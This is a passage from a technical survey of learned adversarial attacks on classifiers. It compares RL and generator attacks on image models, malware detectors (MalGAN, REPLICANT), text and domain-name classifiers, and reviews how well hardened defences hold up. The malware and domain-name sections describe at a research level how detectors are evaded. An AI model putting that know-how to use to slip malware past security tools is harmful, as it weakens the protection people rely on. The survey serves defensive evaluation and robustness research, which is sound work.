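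In one dimension, take $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a reward of $-1.4 + 2\delta$, so the true gradient is 2. The samples 0.1 and −0.1 have rewards of −1.2 and −1.6. Their terms are −1.2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = −12 and −1.6 × (−0.1) / 0.01 = 16, which average to 2. The estimate is exact because the samples are symmetric about $\mu$, which makes it an ordinary finite difference, the 0.4 gap in reward divided by the 0.2 gap in position.

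Two samples on the same side of the mean $\mu$ can give an estimate with the wrong sign. For example, the samples 0.1 and 0.05 receive rewards of −1.2 and −1.3, and their terms, −12 and −6.5, average to −9.25, but the correct sign is positive. Subtracting a baseline of −1.4 from both rewards changes the average to 1.25. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected estimate because $\delta - \mu$ averages zero. Ilyas and colleagues use mirrored pairs, while reinforcement-learning attacks often subtract a baseline.

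Neither remedy does much about the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the reward is roughly linear nearby, an estimate from 50 mirrored pairs uses 100 queries and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues followed such estimates using PGD with momentum. They succeeded in over 99% of targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05, but needed 4,910 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet. Their attack discards its samples after each step, so an obvious improvement is to reuse them.

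### How RIBA reuses its queries

RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, stores every query and fits a small model to the results. It adapts soft actor-critic, which, like AutoAttacker's algorithm, trains an actor against a critic's estimates. Because the image never changes during an attack, neither the actor nor the critic in RIBA takes a state as input, and each episode ends after one step.

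The actor is not a network at all, just a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 3,072 values of the perturbation. The critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units. An attack on image $x$ with label $y$ runs as follows:

1. Submit five random perturbations and store each with its reward.
2. Draw a perturbation $\delta$ from the actor and submit $x + \epsilon \tanh(\delta)$, clipped to valid brightness values. The tanh keeps every change within the budget.
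3. Stop if the classifier errs. Otherwise, store $\delta$ and its reward.
4. Update the critic 40 times to predict the stored rewards from the stored perturbations.
5. Update the actor 120 times to produce perturbations that the critic rates highly, then return to step 2.

The reward compares the probability $p_y$ of the true class with that of its strongest rival:

$$R(\delta) = \max_{k \ne y} \log p_k - \log p_y$$

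The log-ratio of the rival class's probability to the true class's turns positive when the attack succeeds. It also gives the critic a much clearer signal than the plain difference between the two probabilities. If the true class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and the rival's rises from 0.005 to 0.01, the difference changes by only 0.015, but the log-ratio rises by 0.70.

In a standard classifier, this log-ratio equals the difference between the two classes' raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. RIBA's reward is therefore the negative of the margin that Square Attack tracks when it runs on raw scores.

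The actor writes a sample as $\mu + \sigma\xi$, with $\xi$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and follows the critic's gradient at that point instead of using the REINFORCE formula. If the critic were perfect, this would give the same expected gradient as that formula, with no further queries. An imperfect critic may give a wrong gradient, but each new query adds data that can correct the critic. The critic thus serves as a surrogate classifier, except that it models how the target's margin changes around one image.

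The actor's objective also includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely its samples spread. Soft actor-critic adjusts the weight of this bonus to keep entropy near a target. The target is usually minus the number of dimensions, which here would be −3,072, but Krone and colleagues use −3. If every dimension has the same spread, the higher target raises the standard deviation from about 0.09 to about 0.24, so the attack tries more varied perturbations.

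### RIBA's results against Square Attack

Krone and colleagues attacked all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255, and 1,000 such images for each of two ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 0.05. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries, and the query figures cover successes only:

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
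|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |

RIBA clearly outperforms the other attacks on CIFAR-10, using 27% fewer queries on average. However, Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on the same ResNet-18, while the other attacks used their designers' suggested settings. Results on ImageNet are mixed, and they are a better test because RIBA kept nearly all its CIFAR-10 settings there.

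On the vision transformer, RIBA's median query count is 23% lower than Square Attack's, but its mean is 52% higher. The paper's abstract gives only the median. RIBA needs fewer queries on a typical image but must need far more on some others. Its one extra success could have added at most ten queries to the mean, too few to explain the 107-query gap.

On Inception v3, Square Attack has the lower mean and median query counts overall, but on the hardest 5% of images it averaged 2,779 queries (median 2,442), while RIBA averaged 2,069 (median 1,484). Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA is better on difficult images, but this doesn't fit its high mean on the transformer. RIBA also failed on about eight of the 1,000 Inception images, compared with four for Square Attack. If the figures for hard images cover successes only, adding each failure at 10,000 queries would cut RIBA's lead in mean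 queries on those images from 710 to about 150.

The ImageNet attacks also search a much smaller space than the full image. RIBA computes a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it, which reduces the number of values from 150,528 to 3,072 for a 224-pixel image. For Inception v3, whose input is 299 pixels wide, RIBA first repeats the perturbation's values to fill 64 by 64 pixels. This is the only setting that Krone and colleagues changed between targets. Other black-box attacks could reduce their search space in the same way, so a test of the learning method should include this reduction in those attacks too.

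Krone and colleagues varied one setting at a time on 200 CIFAR-10 images, with three random seeds. The full method needed 107 queries on average:

| Change to RIBA | Mean queries |
|---|---|
| No logarithm in the reward | 579 |
| Entropy target of −3,072 | 306 |
| 20 actor updates per query instead of 120 | 120 |
| 160 actor updates per query | 108 |
| One random starting perturbation instead of five | 110 |
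| 20 random starting perturbations | 115 |

The form of the reward matters most, since without the logarithm RIBA would be far less efficient than Square Attack. Krone and colleagues call the repeated updates the main reason for RIBA's efficiency, but six times as many actor updates saved only 13 queries. They didn't test a single update per query, which might do much worse. They also didn't replace the critic with NES while keeping the same reward, so the critic's own benefit is unmeasured. The critic requires about 16,000 small updates for an average CIFAR-10 attack, which a tester who pays by the query may gladly accept.

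RIBA can also draw several perturbations from the actor and submit them together. With batches of eight, it called the classifier 24 times on average instead of 107, and with batches of 64, 13 times. But 13 batches of 64 contain 832 images, nearly eight times as many as without batching, so batching saves time but uses more queries. NES also draws all the samples for a gradient estimate from the same distribution and can submit them together, although Krone and colleagues describe this ability as unique to RIBA.

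### PatchAttack: placing textured patches

RIBA's perturbations are continuous, so it can follow a critic's gradient. An attack that covers part of an image with a patch must make discrete choices, such as where to put the patch, and a policy that gives each option a probability suits this well. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) trained such policies separately for each image. The patches are plainly visible, and the attack limits their area instead of how much each pixel changes.

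The simpler version places three plain rectangles. Its policy is an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence one item at a time, and it outputs the rectangles' corner coordinates in turn. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, but the attack queries the classifier only once the sequence is complete. For an untargeted attack, the reward is

$$r = \ln(1 - p_y) - \frac{A}{\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the area covered and $\sigma$ here sets the penalty for area. REINFORCE then makes every choice in the sequence more or less likely according to this one reward. The sequence is therefore a convenient way to describe a probability distribution over whole layouts. It gives the agent no chance to see how the classifier responds to one rectangle before it places the next.

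Plain rectangles hide parts of the image but add little that resembles another class, so they work badly in targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues therefore built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran training photographs through VGG-19, recorded which of its features tended to occur together, and grouped the results into 30 clusters per class. For each cluster, they then optimised random noise into an image that matched it. This requires a pretrained network and many training images, so the attack relies on more outside information than Square Attack does.

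In the textured version, an agent makes five choices for a square patch of fixed size: two coordinates for its position in the image, one of the 30 textures, and two coordinates for the piece to cut from that texture. If the best patch doesn't fool the classifier, it stays in place and a new agent learns to add another.

On ResNet-50, the coloured rectangles and the textured patches both cut accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% or less. The rectangles took about 9,700 queries and covered 5.4% of the image. The textured patches took 1,137 queries and covered 5.1% in total, using up to four patches that each covered 4%. In targeted attacks, the rectangles produced the chosen class for 25.9% of images, while up to ten textured patches did so for 99.7%, with 8,643 queries.

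To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, Yang and colleagues gave the same dictionary to Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a random search that proposes changes and sometimes accepts worse ones:

| Attack with the texture dictionary | Success measure | Area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, random sampling | 1.1% accuracy left | 5.4% | 3,522.5 |
| Untargeted, reinforcement learning | 0.3% accuracy left | 5.1% | 1,137 |
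| Targeted, random sampling | 99.8% reach the target class | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Targeted, reinforcement learning | 99.7% reach the target class | 10.0% | 8,643 |

The dictionary evidently accounts for most of the success, since random sampling does nearly as well with it. The reinforcement-learning agent uses far fewer queries than the sampler, but their stopping rules probably differ. A limit of 10,000 queries divided among four patches allows 2,500 per patch. If the sampler placed 1,409 patches across 1,000 images and spent 2,500 queries on each patch, its average would be exactly 3,522.5 queries per image. The targeted figure likewise fits 2,869 patches at 5,000 queries each. The agent stops when its reward levels off, and a sampler with a similar rule might close much of the gap.

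A stronger random search does much better than PatchAttack on small patches. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with random coloured squares inside a patch, then repeatedly tries moving the patch or recolouring a small square within it, and keeps only changes that reduce the margin. With one patch of 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, it succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG and 79.5% against ResNet, compared with 46.1% and 49.0% for PatchAttack. It also used fewer queries, averaging 2,160 against VGG, compared with 6,085 for PatchAttack.

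This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PatchAttack can only use pieces cut from its dictionary, while the random search can give every pixel in the patch any colour. PatchAttack was also designed to place several larger patches. But a tester who wants the strongest small patch should start with the random search.

### The remember-and-forget attack

Changing scattered pixels is another discrete problem. In *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, Song, Ko and Jung (2025) first tried an agent that changed one pixel at a time and received a reward after each change. Training was unstable. They attribute this to the order of the changes, because the same set of pixel changes gives the same final image in any order, but the return can differ.

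In their design, the reward at each step was the total fall in the true class's probability so far. Suppose changing one pixel lowers that probability by 0.3, changing another lowers it by 0.1, and the effects add up. Changing the stronger pixel first gives rewards of 0.3 and then 0.4, for an undiscounted return of 0.7. Changing the weaker one first gives 0.1 and then 0.4, for a return of 0.5, even though the final image is the same. This problem comes partly from the choice of reward. If each step had been rewarded only for the fall it caused, both orders would have returned 0.4.

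Song and colleagues switched to one-step REINFORCE for their attack, RFPAR, which works in rounds. A convolutional network takes the image and outputs Gaussian distributions for the positions and colours of a few pixels, about two for a 224-pixel image. The attack sets each colour channel of those pixels to zero or full brightness. The reward is the fall in the true class's probability, plus one if the label changes.

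In the "remember" part, a memory keeps the best image so far. When the best reward has barely improved for three iterations, the "forget" part resets the network and memory and starts a new round from that image. Each round adds a few more changed pixels. The network may work on several images at once, since Song and colleagues say that without the memory it tends to find weaknesses the images share. The resets keep the network from building up experience as a trained attacker would.

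On average across six ImageNet classifiers, RFPAR succeeded on 86.9% of images with 507 queries and 171 changed values (57 pixels if all three channels change). Pixle, a random search that copies pixels from one part of the image to another, succeeded on 75.0% with 683 queries and 315 changed values. RFPAR had its lowest success rate, 64.1%, on the vision transformer ViT-B. Doubling its iteration limit raised that rate to 83.4% but also increased the query count from 613 to 995.

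The study leaves out Sparse-RS, which also has a version for scattered pixels. Croce and colleagues reported that with 150 pixels this version fooled VGG on every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 4.2%. The classifiers and limits differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two attacks, but they make Sparse-RS a more demanding baseline than Pixle.

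Ablations suggest why RFPAR works. Resetting the network without the memory made almost no difference, adding the memory raised success considerably, and using both worked best. The memory keeps the best image found so far, as Square Attack and Sparse-RS also do. Song and colleagues did not test random proposals in place of the trained network with the memory kept, so it is unclear how much the policy learns in a round.

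### What remains without state and sequence

A reinforcement-learning problem with one step and no state is ordinary optimisation of a noisy or unknown function. The discount has no effect, and the agent never has to work out which earlier action led to a later reward. The remaining tools, such as a sampling distribution, a model fitted to past queries and a bonus for varied samples, can still make the search effective, as RIBA's CIFAR-10 results suggest, but they don't provide any advantage in planning.

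*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its agent keeps both state and sequence. The target classifier returns only labels. The attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and restores groups of changed values to their originals, keeping each restoration only if the label stays wrong. At each step, the agent chooses one of seven combinations of group size and ordering rule. Its state includes how many changed values remain, how recent choices worked out and how many queries are left. The agent normally carries its weights from image to image, but Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that starts afresh on each image.

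They ran targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images with 2,000 queries each. Fewer changed values are better:

| Method of choosing | Median values still changed |
|---|---|
| Agent with state, learning across images | 24.5 |
| One fixed choice throughout | 25.5 |
| Agent that cannot see the state | 44.5 |
| Agent reset for each image | 122.5 |

The state clearly helps the agent, but a fixed rule that needs no training does about as well. The rule counts how often each group's values were restored successfully in the attack's earlier queries on the same image, then restores the groups with the highest counts first.

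The reset agent does badly because one image provides too little experience. Each decision uses up to 32 queries, and the network starts training only after 128 decisions, which most attacks never reach. RIBA can start afresh because it has much less to learn. Each query gives it a reward for one perturbation, and it doesn't need to learn how the best action changes as the attack proceeds.

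## Malware, text and network-traffic classifiers

On images, PGD is fast and usually stronger than a trained attacker. It is much less effective on programs, sentences and domain names, because these cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts and following the gradient often leads to inputs that do not exist.

### Why gradients help less

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as whether it calls a certain system function, and then classifies the list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. A gradient can exist only in the feature space, and detectors built from decision trees have no useful gradient even there.

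Suppose a detector computes the score $2a - 1.2b + 0.5c - 1$ from three yes-or-no features and flags a program when the score is above zero. A malicious program with features (1, 0, 0) scores 1. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 would change the features to (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which no program can have. Removing feature $a$ would lower the score to −1, but the malware may need $a$ to work. Adding $b$ would lower the score to −0.2, which is enough to pass. But if the code that adds $b$ also adds $c$, the score is 0.3 and the detector still flags the program. *Intriguing Properties* calls by-products like $c$ side-effect features.

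In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that guiding an attack with a feature-space gradient can make it slower and less successful. They attacked a classifier that detects domain names generated by malware to find its control server. The classifier converts each name into 20 numerical features, which projected gradient descent (PGD) can perturb directly. They then searched for edits of up to three characters that moved a name's features in the direction PGD had chosen. Even a search that tried every edit at each step succeeded on only 56% of names and took 23 seconds per name. The same search succeeded on 85% and took 0.4 seconds per name when guided instead by the classifier's loss on real names. Eykholt and colleagues think PGD lowered the success rate because some of the feature values it targeted match no real name.

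The same problem affects adversarial training. The original classifier correctly classified 19% of adversarial domain names. Training on feature lists generated by PGD raised this to 29% but cut clean accuracy from 92% to 82%. Training on real altered names raised it to 45% without reducing clean accuracy.

### MalGAN: a generator that adds features

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which works entirely in feature space. It represents each program as a list of 160 ones and zeros that record which system functions the program calls. The generator takes a malicious program's list $m$ and ten random numbers $z$, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. MalGAN adds every feature whose value is above 0.5 and never removes existing ones, since removing a function call could break the program.

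Rounding to zero or one would block the gradient, so training uses the unrounded output $o$:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\, \log D(\max(m, o))$$

Here $D$ is a substitute detector that estimates the probability that a program is malicious. If $m$ is (1, 0, 0, 1) and $o$ is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the substitute receives (1, 0.9, 0.4, 1) during training, and the finished attack uses (1, 1, 0, 1). The gradient reaches the generator only through the two features the program lacked.

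The substitute serves as the GAN's discriminator. It learns to copy the target by training on the target's labels for newly generated lists and some benign programs, and it keeps training as the generator changes. AdvGAN's distillation by queries later also trained a copy of the target alongside the generator.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six detectors, which detected 92% to 96% of unaltered test malware. After the attack, none detected more than 0.2%, or 2.1% when the attacker's training data did not overlap with the detector's. One of the six, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), still detected 91% of test malware after a gradient attack through a substitute network. Retraining the random forest on MalGAN's output raised its detection rate to 100%, but one more epoch of generator training reduced it to zero.

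These results assume a strong attacker who knows exactly which features the detector uses, has large collections of malicious and benign programs, and can query the detector without limit. The training set held about 32,000 malicious programs, and the detection rate fell to nearly zero after about 40 epochs. If the attacker submits a new version of every malicious program in each epoch, reaching that point takes about 1.3 million queries.

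It is also unclear how much the generator learned about individual programs. The loss does not penalize added features, and Hu and Tan do not report how many the generator adds. One large, fixed set of additions might have worked for nearly every program, and they did not test random additions.

The main criticism of MalGAN came from Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), who pointed out in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* that the attacker must know the full feature space, and that nobody had shown a general way to turn a feature list back into a working program. MalGAN's near-zero detection rates therefore apply to feature lists rather than files. A 2021 survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, likewise classes MalGAN as a feature-space attack and the later reinforcement-learning attacks as problem-space.

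### Agents that edit real files

Anderson and colleagues avoided the mapping problem by having an agent edit the file itself. It chooses from a fixed list of edits that are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and may make up to ten. It receives a reward of 10 if the detector then labels the file benign, and nothing otherwise. The detector was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, and the agent saw only its labels. After 50,000 training edits, these were the evasion rates on new files that the detector had originally caught:

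| Malware collection | Trained agent | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sample | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut family | 10% | 9% |
| Adware | 19% | 18% |

Each row covers at most 200 files, so even the three-point gap on ransomware is within sampling error. The agent often needed slightly fewer edits, but almost all of its success came from the list of edits it could choose from. It had little to learn from, since only 1% to 5% of its training edits produced an evasive file and a reward.

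Some of these successes were not valid either. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked. Retraining the detector on evasive ransomware cut the agent's success rate from 12% to 8%, but the editing software had left recognisable marks in the files, so the detector may have learned to spot the software instead of the malware.

Later papers reported much higher evasion rates. *MERLIN* (2022) evaded two neural-network detectors on 100% and 98% of files and a decision-tree detector on up to 74.2%. Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *The Power of MEME*, reduced the number of queries to the target by training a surrogate on the target's labels and using the surrogate to train the agent. With 2,048 training queries per target, their agent evaded three published detectors and one antivirus product on 32% to 73% of files.

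Such rates are weak evidence of learning unless random edits from the same list are tested too. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) makes that comparison against a decision-tree detector. Its best agent succeeded on 53.84% of files, while random edits succeeded on 36.88%. The agent had therefore learned something useful, but random edits achieved more than two-thirds of its success rate.

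### REPLICANT: the same edits for every attack

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tests attacks on seven Android malware detectors and gives nearly all the attacks the same set of permitted changes, so differences in success should come from how an attack chooses its changes.

REPLICANT's agent first chooses whether to query the detector or change the app. If it changes the app, it picks one of several thousand possible additions (1,739 to 4,804, depending on the features in use). The agent loses 1 point for each change and for each query on which the detector still flags the app, and it gains 100 points for evasion. An attack that makes six changes and succeeds on its second query therefore earns 100 − 6 − 1 = 93 points. Under this scoring, the agent learns to make several changes before querying the detector.

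Training uses only a surrogate detector, so the agent has no target queries to earn back, unlike the image agents of Domico and colleagues. It can then make up to 20 queries per app on the target, which returns only labels. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, which differed in detector type, features or training year. In the "matched" combinations, the two differed only in which apps they had trained on:

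| Attack | Success, matched | Success, all combinations | Queries per app, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| MEME's agent | 89.8% | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| MAB, a bandit | 85.6% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| APG, a per-input attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| MERLIN's agent | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.3 |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Across all combinations, random changes succeed three-quarters as often as REPLICANT. The gap of 19 percentage points is much stronger evidence of learning than Anderson and colleagues had. REPLICANT's advantage is largest where random changes usually fail. Against DRMD, a detector also trained by reinforcement learning, random changes succeeded on 16.8% of apps in the matched setting and REPLICANT on 90.2%.

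MERLIN's agent, which had high success rates on Windows files, does no better here than random changes. The bandit learns which changes tend to work but uses no information about the app it is changing, yet it closes about three-fifths of the gap between random changes and REPLICANT. Much of what an agent can learn here therefore seems to be a general ranking of the changes.

The comparison is not quite equal, because REPLICANT trained on 25,000 episodes and MERLIN's agent on 1,000. McFadden and colleagues also adapted the older agents from Windows to Android and mostly kept their original settings. More training, which would have required no target queries, might have narrowed the gap.

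REPLICANT's advantage over random changes also depends on how apps are labelled. In the main test, an app counts as malware if at least two antivirus scanners flag it. With a threshold of four, REPLICANT's success rate rises to 94.1% and that of random changes to 81.8%, which narrows the gap to 12 points. Both tests include only malware that every detector caught before the attack, so the success rates leave out the detectors' ordinary errors. With the threshold of two, detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of 2022 malware without any attack.

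McFadden and colleagues also used the agent to fool the surrogate, then submitted the resulting apps to the target. Of these transferred apps, 43.3% succeeded, compared with 78.8% when the agent attacked the target directly. However, the direct attack had up to 20 queries and needed up to three on average to overtake the transferred apps' success rate. A tester limited to one query per app would do about as well or better with the transferred apps.

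McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each change affects an app's features, then tested the detectors on the resulting feature lists. Unlike MalGAN's lists, each list corresponds to a specific set of changes to a real app. The success rates are accurate only if every altered app would run, and two of the ten files that Anderson and colleagues checked did not.

### Training detectors on the agent's successes

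In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a machine-learning model from a commercial antivirus product on evasive examples generated by an agent. The model classifies reports of what a program did when run in an isolated environment. Running every altered program would have taken about seven years, so they altered the reports directly, within the limits of what a real program could do. This took 45 hours. Several rounds of attack and retraining cut the attack's success rate from about 100% to about zero.

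They also offer a formal guarantee. If evasion earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, an agent's average reward is its success rate. The detector is "$p$-robust" when the best possible agent averages $1 - p$. Training may not find that agent, so a failed attack gives only an estimate of $p$. The guarantee covers only the changes the agent was allowed to make.

McFadden and colleagues tested both limits. They ran 15 rounds of hardening, training a new agent in each round with access to the detector's scores and adding every evasive example found along the way to the training data. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with APG. Then they attacked all of them with both methods:

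| Detectors hardened with | REPLICANT's success | APG's success |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Averaged over the seven detectors, hardening with REPLICANT protects better against both attacks than hardening with APG, probably because an agent tries many different combinations of changes while it learns, whereas APG always picks the change that looks best. APG still succeeded on 51.2% of apps against one detector, HCC. In the first month of testing, hardening with REPLICANT also lowered the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 on unattacked apps, while hardening with APG lowered it to 77.3.

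The protection largely disappears when the attacker can make changes that were not used in the hardening. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the permitted changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded on 8.7% of apps, but one with the full set succeeded on 91.3%. A low attack success rate after hardening is therefore strong evidence of robustness only against the changes used in training.

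Detectors also need regular updates as apps change, and ordinary updates weaken the protection that hardening provides. When McFadden and colleagues added 400 newly labelled apps to the hardened detectors' training data each month, REPLICANT's average success over three years was 19.4%. Adding a round of hardening to each update kept the average at 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on unattacked apps as updates alone. But these attackers were never retrained. Against hardened detectors without updates, such an attacker succeeded on 0.1% of apps and a freshly trained one on 9.9%, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed on more than 0.6%.

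### Text and domain names

Attacks on text classifiers are usually limited to replacing words. *Learning to Attack* (2020) trains a policy to choose which word to replace and which substitute to use from a list prepared for that word, such as a list of synonyms. The policy can learn from the classifier's scores or only from its labels. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has just 200 single replacements but about $7 \times 10^{20}$ possible versions, so choosing replacements in a good order could save many queries.

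*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) trains a generator in which one network reads the text and another writes the altered version, deciding at each word or character whether to change it. Because choosing a word is a discrete step, training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for the finished text.

The list of allowed substitutes matters for text attacks as the set of permitted changes does for malware, so a fair test should include random choices from the same list. People also need to check that the original label still fits, as in the GAN test by Song, Shu and colleagues. If an attack changes "fine acting" to "passable acting" in a film review, the sentence is still grammatical but no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that changes its label may be right.

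The domain-name classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked gives a measured comparison on short strings. Network defenders can use such a classifier to spot infected machines from the names they look up, though it sees only the name and not the rest of the traffic. Each attack could make up to three character edits to each of 2,000 names, half of them generated by malware:

| How the attack chooses edits | Success rate | Mean edits per success | Time per name |
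|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 23% | 1.84 | 0.09 s |
| Fixed ranking learned from 500 names | 45% | 1.61 | 0.28 s |
| Simulated annealing, a random search | 62% | 2.28 | 1.00 s |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 70% | 2.56 | 0.40 s |
| Trying every edit at each step | 85% | 1.24 | 0.36 s |

The agent clearly beats random edits, but trying every edit succeeds more often and is slightly faster. The agent could still be useful when queries are limited, because it ranks edits without submitting each one. An exhaustive search has to submit all 756 possible single-character edits of a ten-character name if letters and digits are allowed. Eykholt and colleagues measured time, not queries, so it is unknown how many queries the agent would save.

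The agent's 70% may also overstate its success on new names, because Eykholt and colleagues trained it on all the names in the test set. Half of the names were legitimate, and editing a legitimate name produces the address of a different site, so an attack can fool the classifier without preserving the name's function. Success on the malware-generated names is therefore the more meaningful measure.

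## Testing hardened classifiers, and hardening classifiers with trained attackers

On an undefended image classifier, PGD already succeeds on nearly every image, so a generator or agent can at best match its success rate. PGD fails on many images when the classifier is hardened. Some of those images may still have a perturbation within the budget that fools the classifier, and a trained attacker might find it.

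### AdvGAN and the MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result is first place in the *MNIST Challenge*, a public contest (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The organizers published the training code of an adversarially trained digit classifier but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted perturbed copies of all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Entries ranked higher if they reduced the classifier's accuracy more.

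AdvGAN's score of 92.76% is the accuracy the classifier kept under attack, not the attack's success rate. The classifier mislabelled only 724 of the 10,000 images, and it would have got some of those wrong without an attack. The runner-up, which ran PGD against three separately trained copies of the network, produced 646 errors. AdvGAN still heads this black-box list, but the organisers stopped taking entries about three weeks after it was submitted.

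Xiao and colleagues also attacked a public copy of the network whose weights they knew. The contest's organisers later released the secret weights and opened a second list for white-box attacks, which ran until 2022:

| Attack | Copy of the network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Xiao and colleagues ran it | Public | 93.66% |
| AdvGAN | Public | 88.93% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Contest | 92.52% |
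| PGD, 100 steps, best of 50 restarts | Contest | 89.62% |
| Square Attack (2020) | Contest | 88.25% |
| Best entry (2021) | Contest | 88.00% |

AdvGAN beat PGD by 4.7 points on the public copy. On the contest's copy, restarts alone improved PGD by 2.9 points, so much of AdvGAN's lead probably came from a PGD baseline that stopped too early. The two copies have different weights, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but AdvGAN does not seem to have found a weakness that a thorough gradient attack would miss.

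The generator attack may have taken less computation, though. Fifty restarts of 100 steps take 5,000 gradients per image, or 50 million for the 10,000 test images. A generator trained for 60 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images would need 3.6 million.

In their other tests of defences, Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know about the defence. They trained AdvGAN against an ordinary classifier, then tried its perturbations on classifiers with the same architecture, each hardened with one of three kinds of adversarial training. This is a transfer test, although they call it semi-whitebox. AdvGAN succeeded on 5.6% to 29.5% of images. It beat FGSM and a slower optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 cases, but the comparison did not include PGD or any attack designed for transfer.

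AdvGAN's highest attack success rate, 29.5%, came against a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained against an iterative attack, which should have been the hardest of the three defences to beat. FGSM and the optimisation-based attack also had their best results there, at 22.8% and 21.4%. Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, so most of these successes may be images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. AdvGAN's real contribution would then be closer to its lead of seven or eight points over the other two attacks.

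### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes better per-input attacks and a wider range of defences. AT is an adversarially trained classifier. HGD puts a trained denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. RS, or randomized smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. NRP and DiffPure both try to clean the image first, NRP with a purpose-built network and DiffPure with a diffusion model. The attacks did not use the defences' weights. The untargeted success rates in per cent were:

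| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| GRA, gradient-based | 49.7 | 73.6 | 43.1 | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| LTP, generator | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| OPS, per-input | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA, per-input on a retrained surrogate | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

LTP is the best generator overall in the benchmark, but GRA beats it against every defence except HGD. On the adversarially trained classifier, LTP is only 1.4 points ahead of I-FGSM, which hardly transfers.

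Both figures probably consist mostly of the ordinary errors discussed in the section on fair tests. The lowest success rate of any untargeted attack on the classifier is 38.4%. If its error rate on clean images is about the same, LTP fools it on only about 4% of the images it would otherwise get right. The same calculation gives 18% for GRA, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. Adversarial training therefore stops LTP almost completely, but not the best per-input attacks.

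The HGD result is less of a breakthrough for generators than it looks, because LTP already averaged 99.0% on the three unseen convolutional networks without defences. The denoiser lowered that by less than two points, while GRA fell from 83.3% to 73.6% and I-FGSM from 29.3% to 5.9%. The denoiser probably removes noise of the kind I-FGSM produces but leaves LTP's regular, repeated texture mostly intact. That texture then fools the ordinary classifier behind the denoiser as easily as it fools any other. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and a robust network probably relies less on the features that LTP learned to disrupt.

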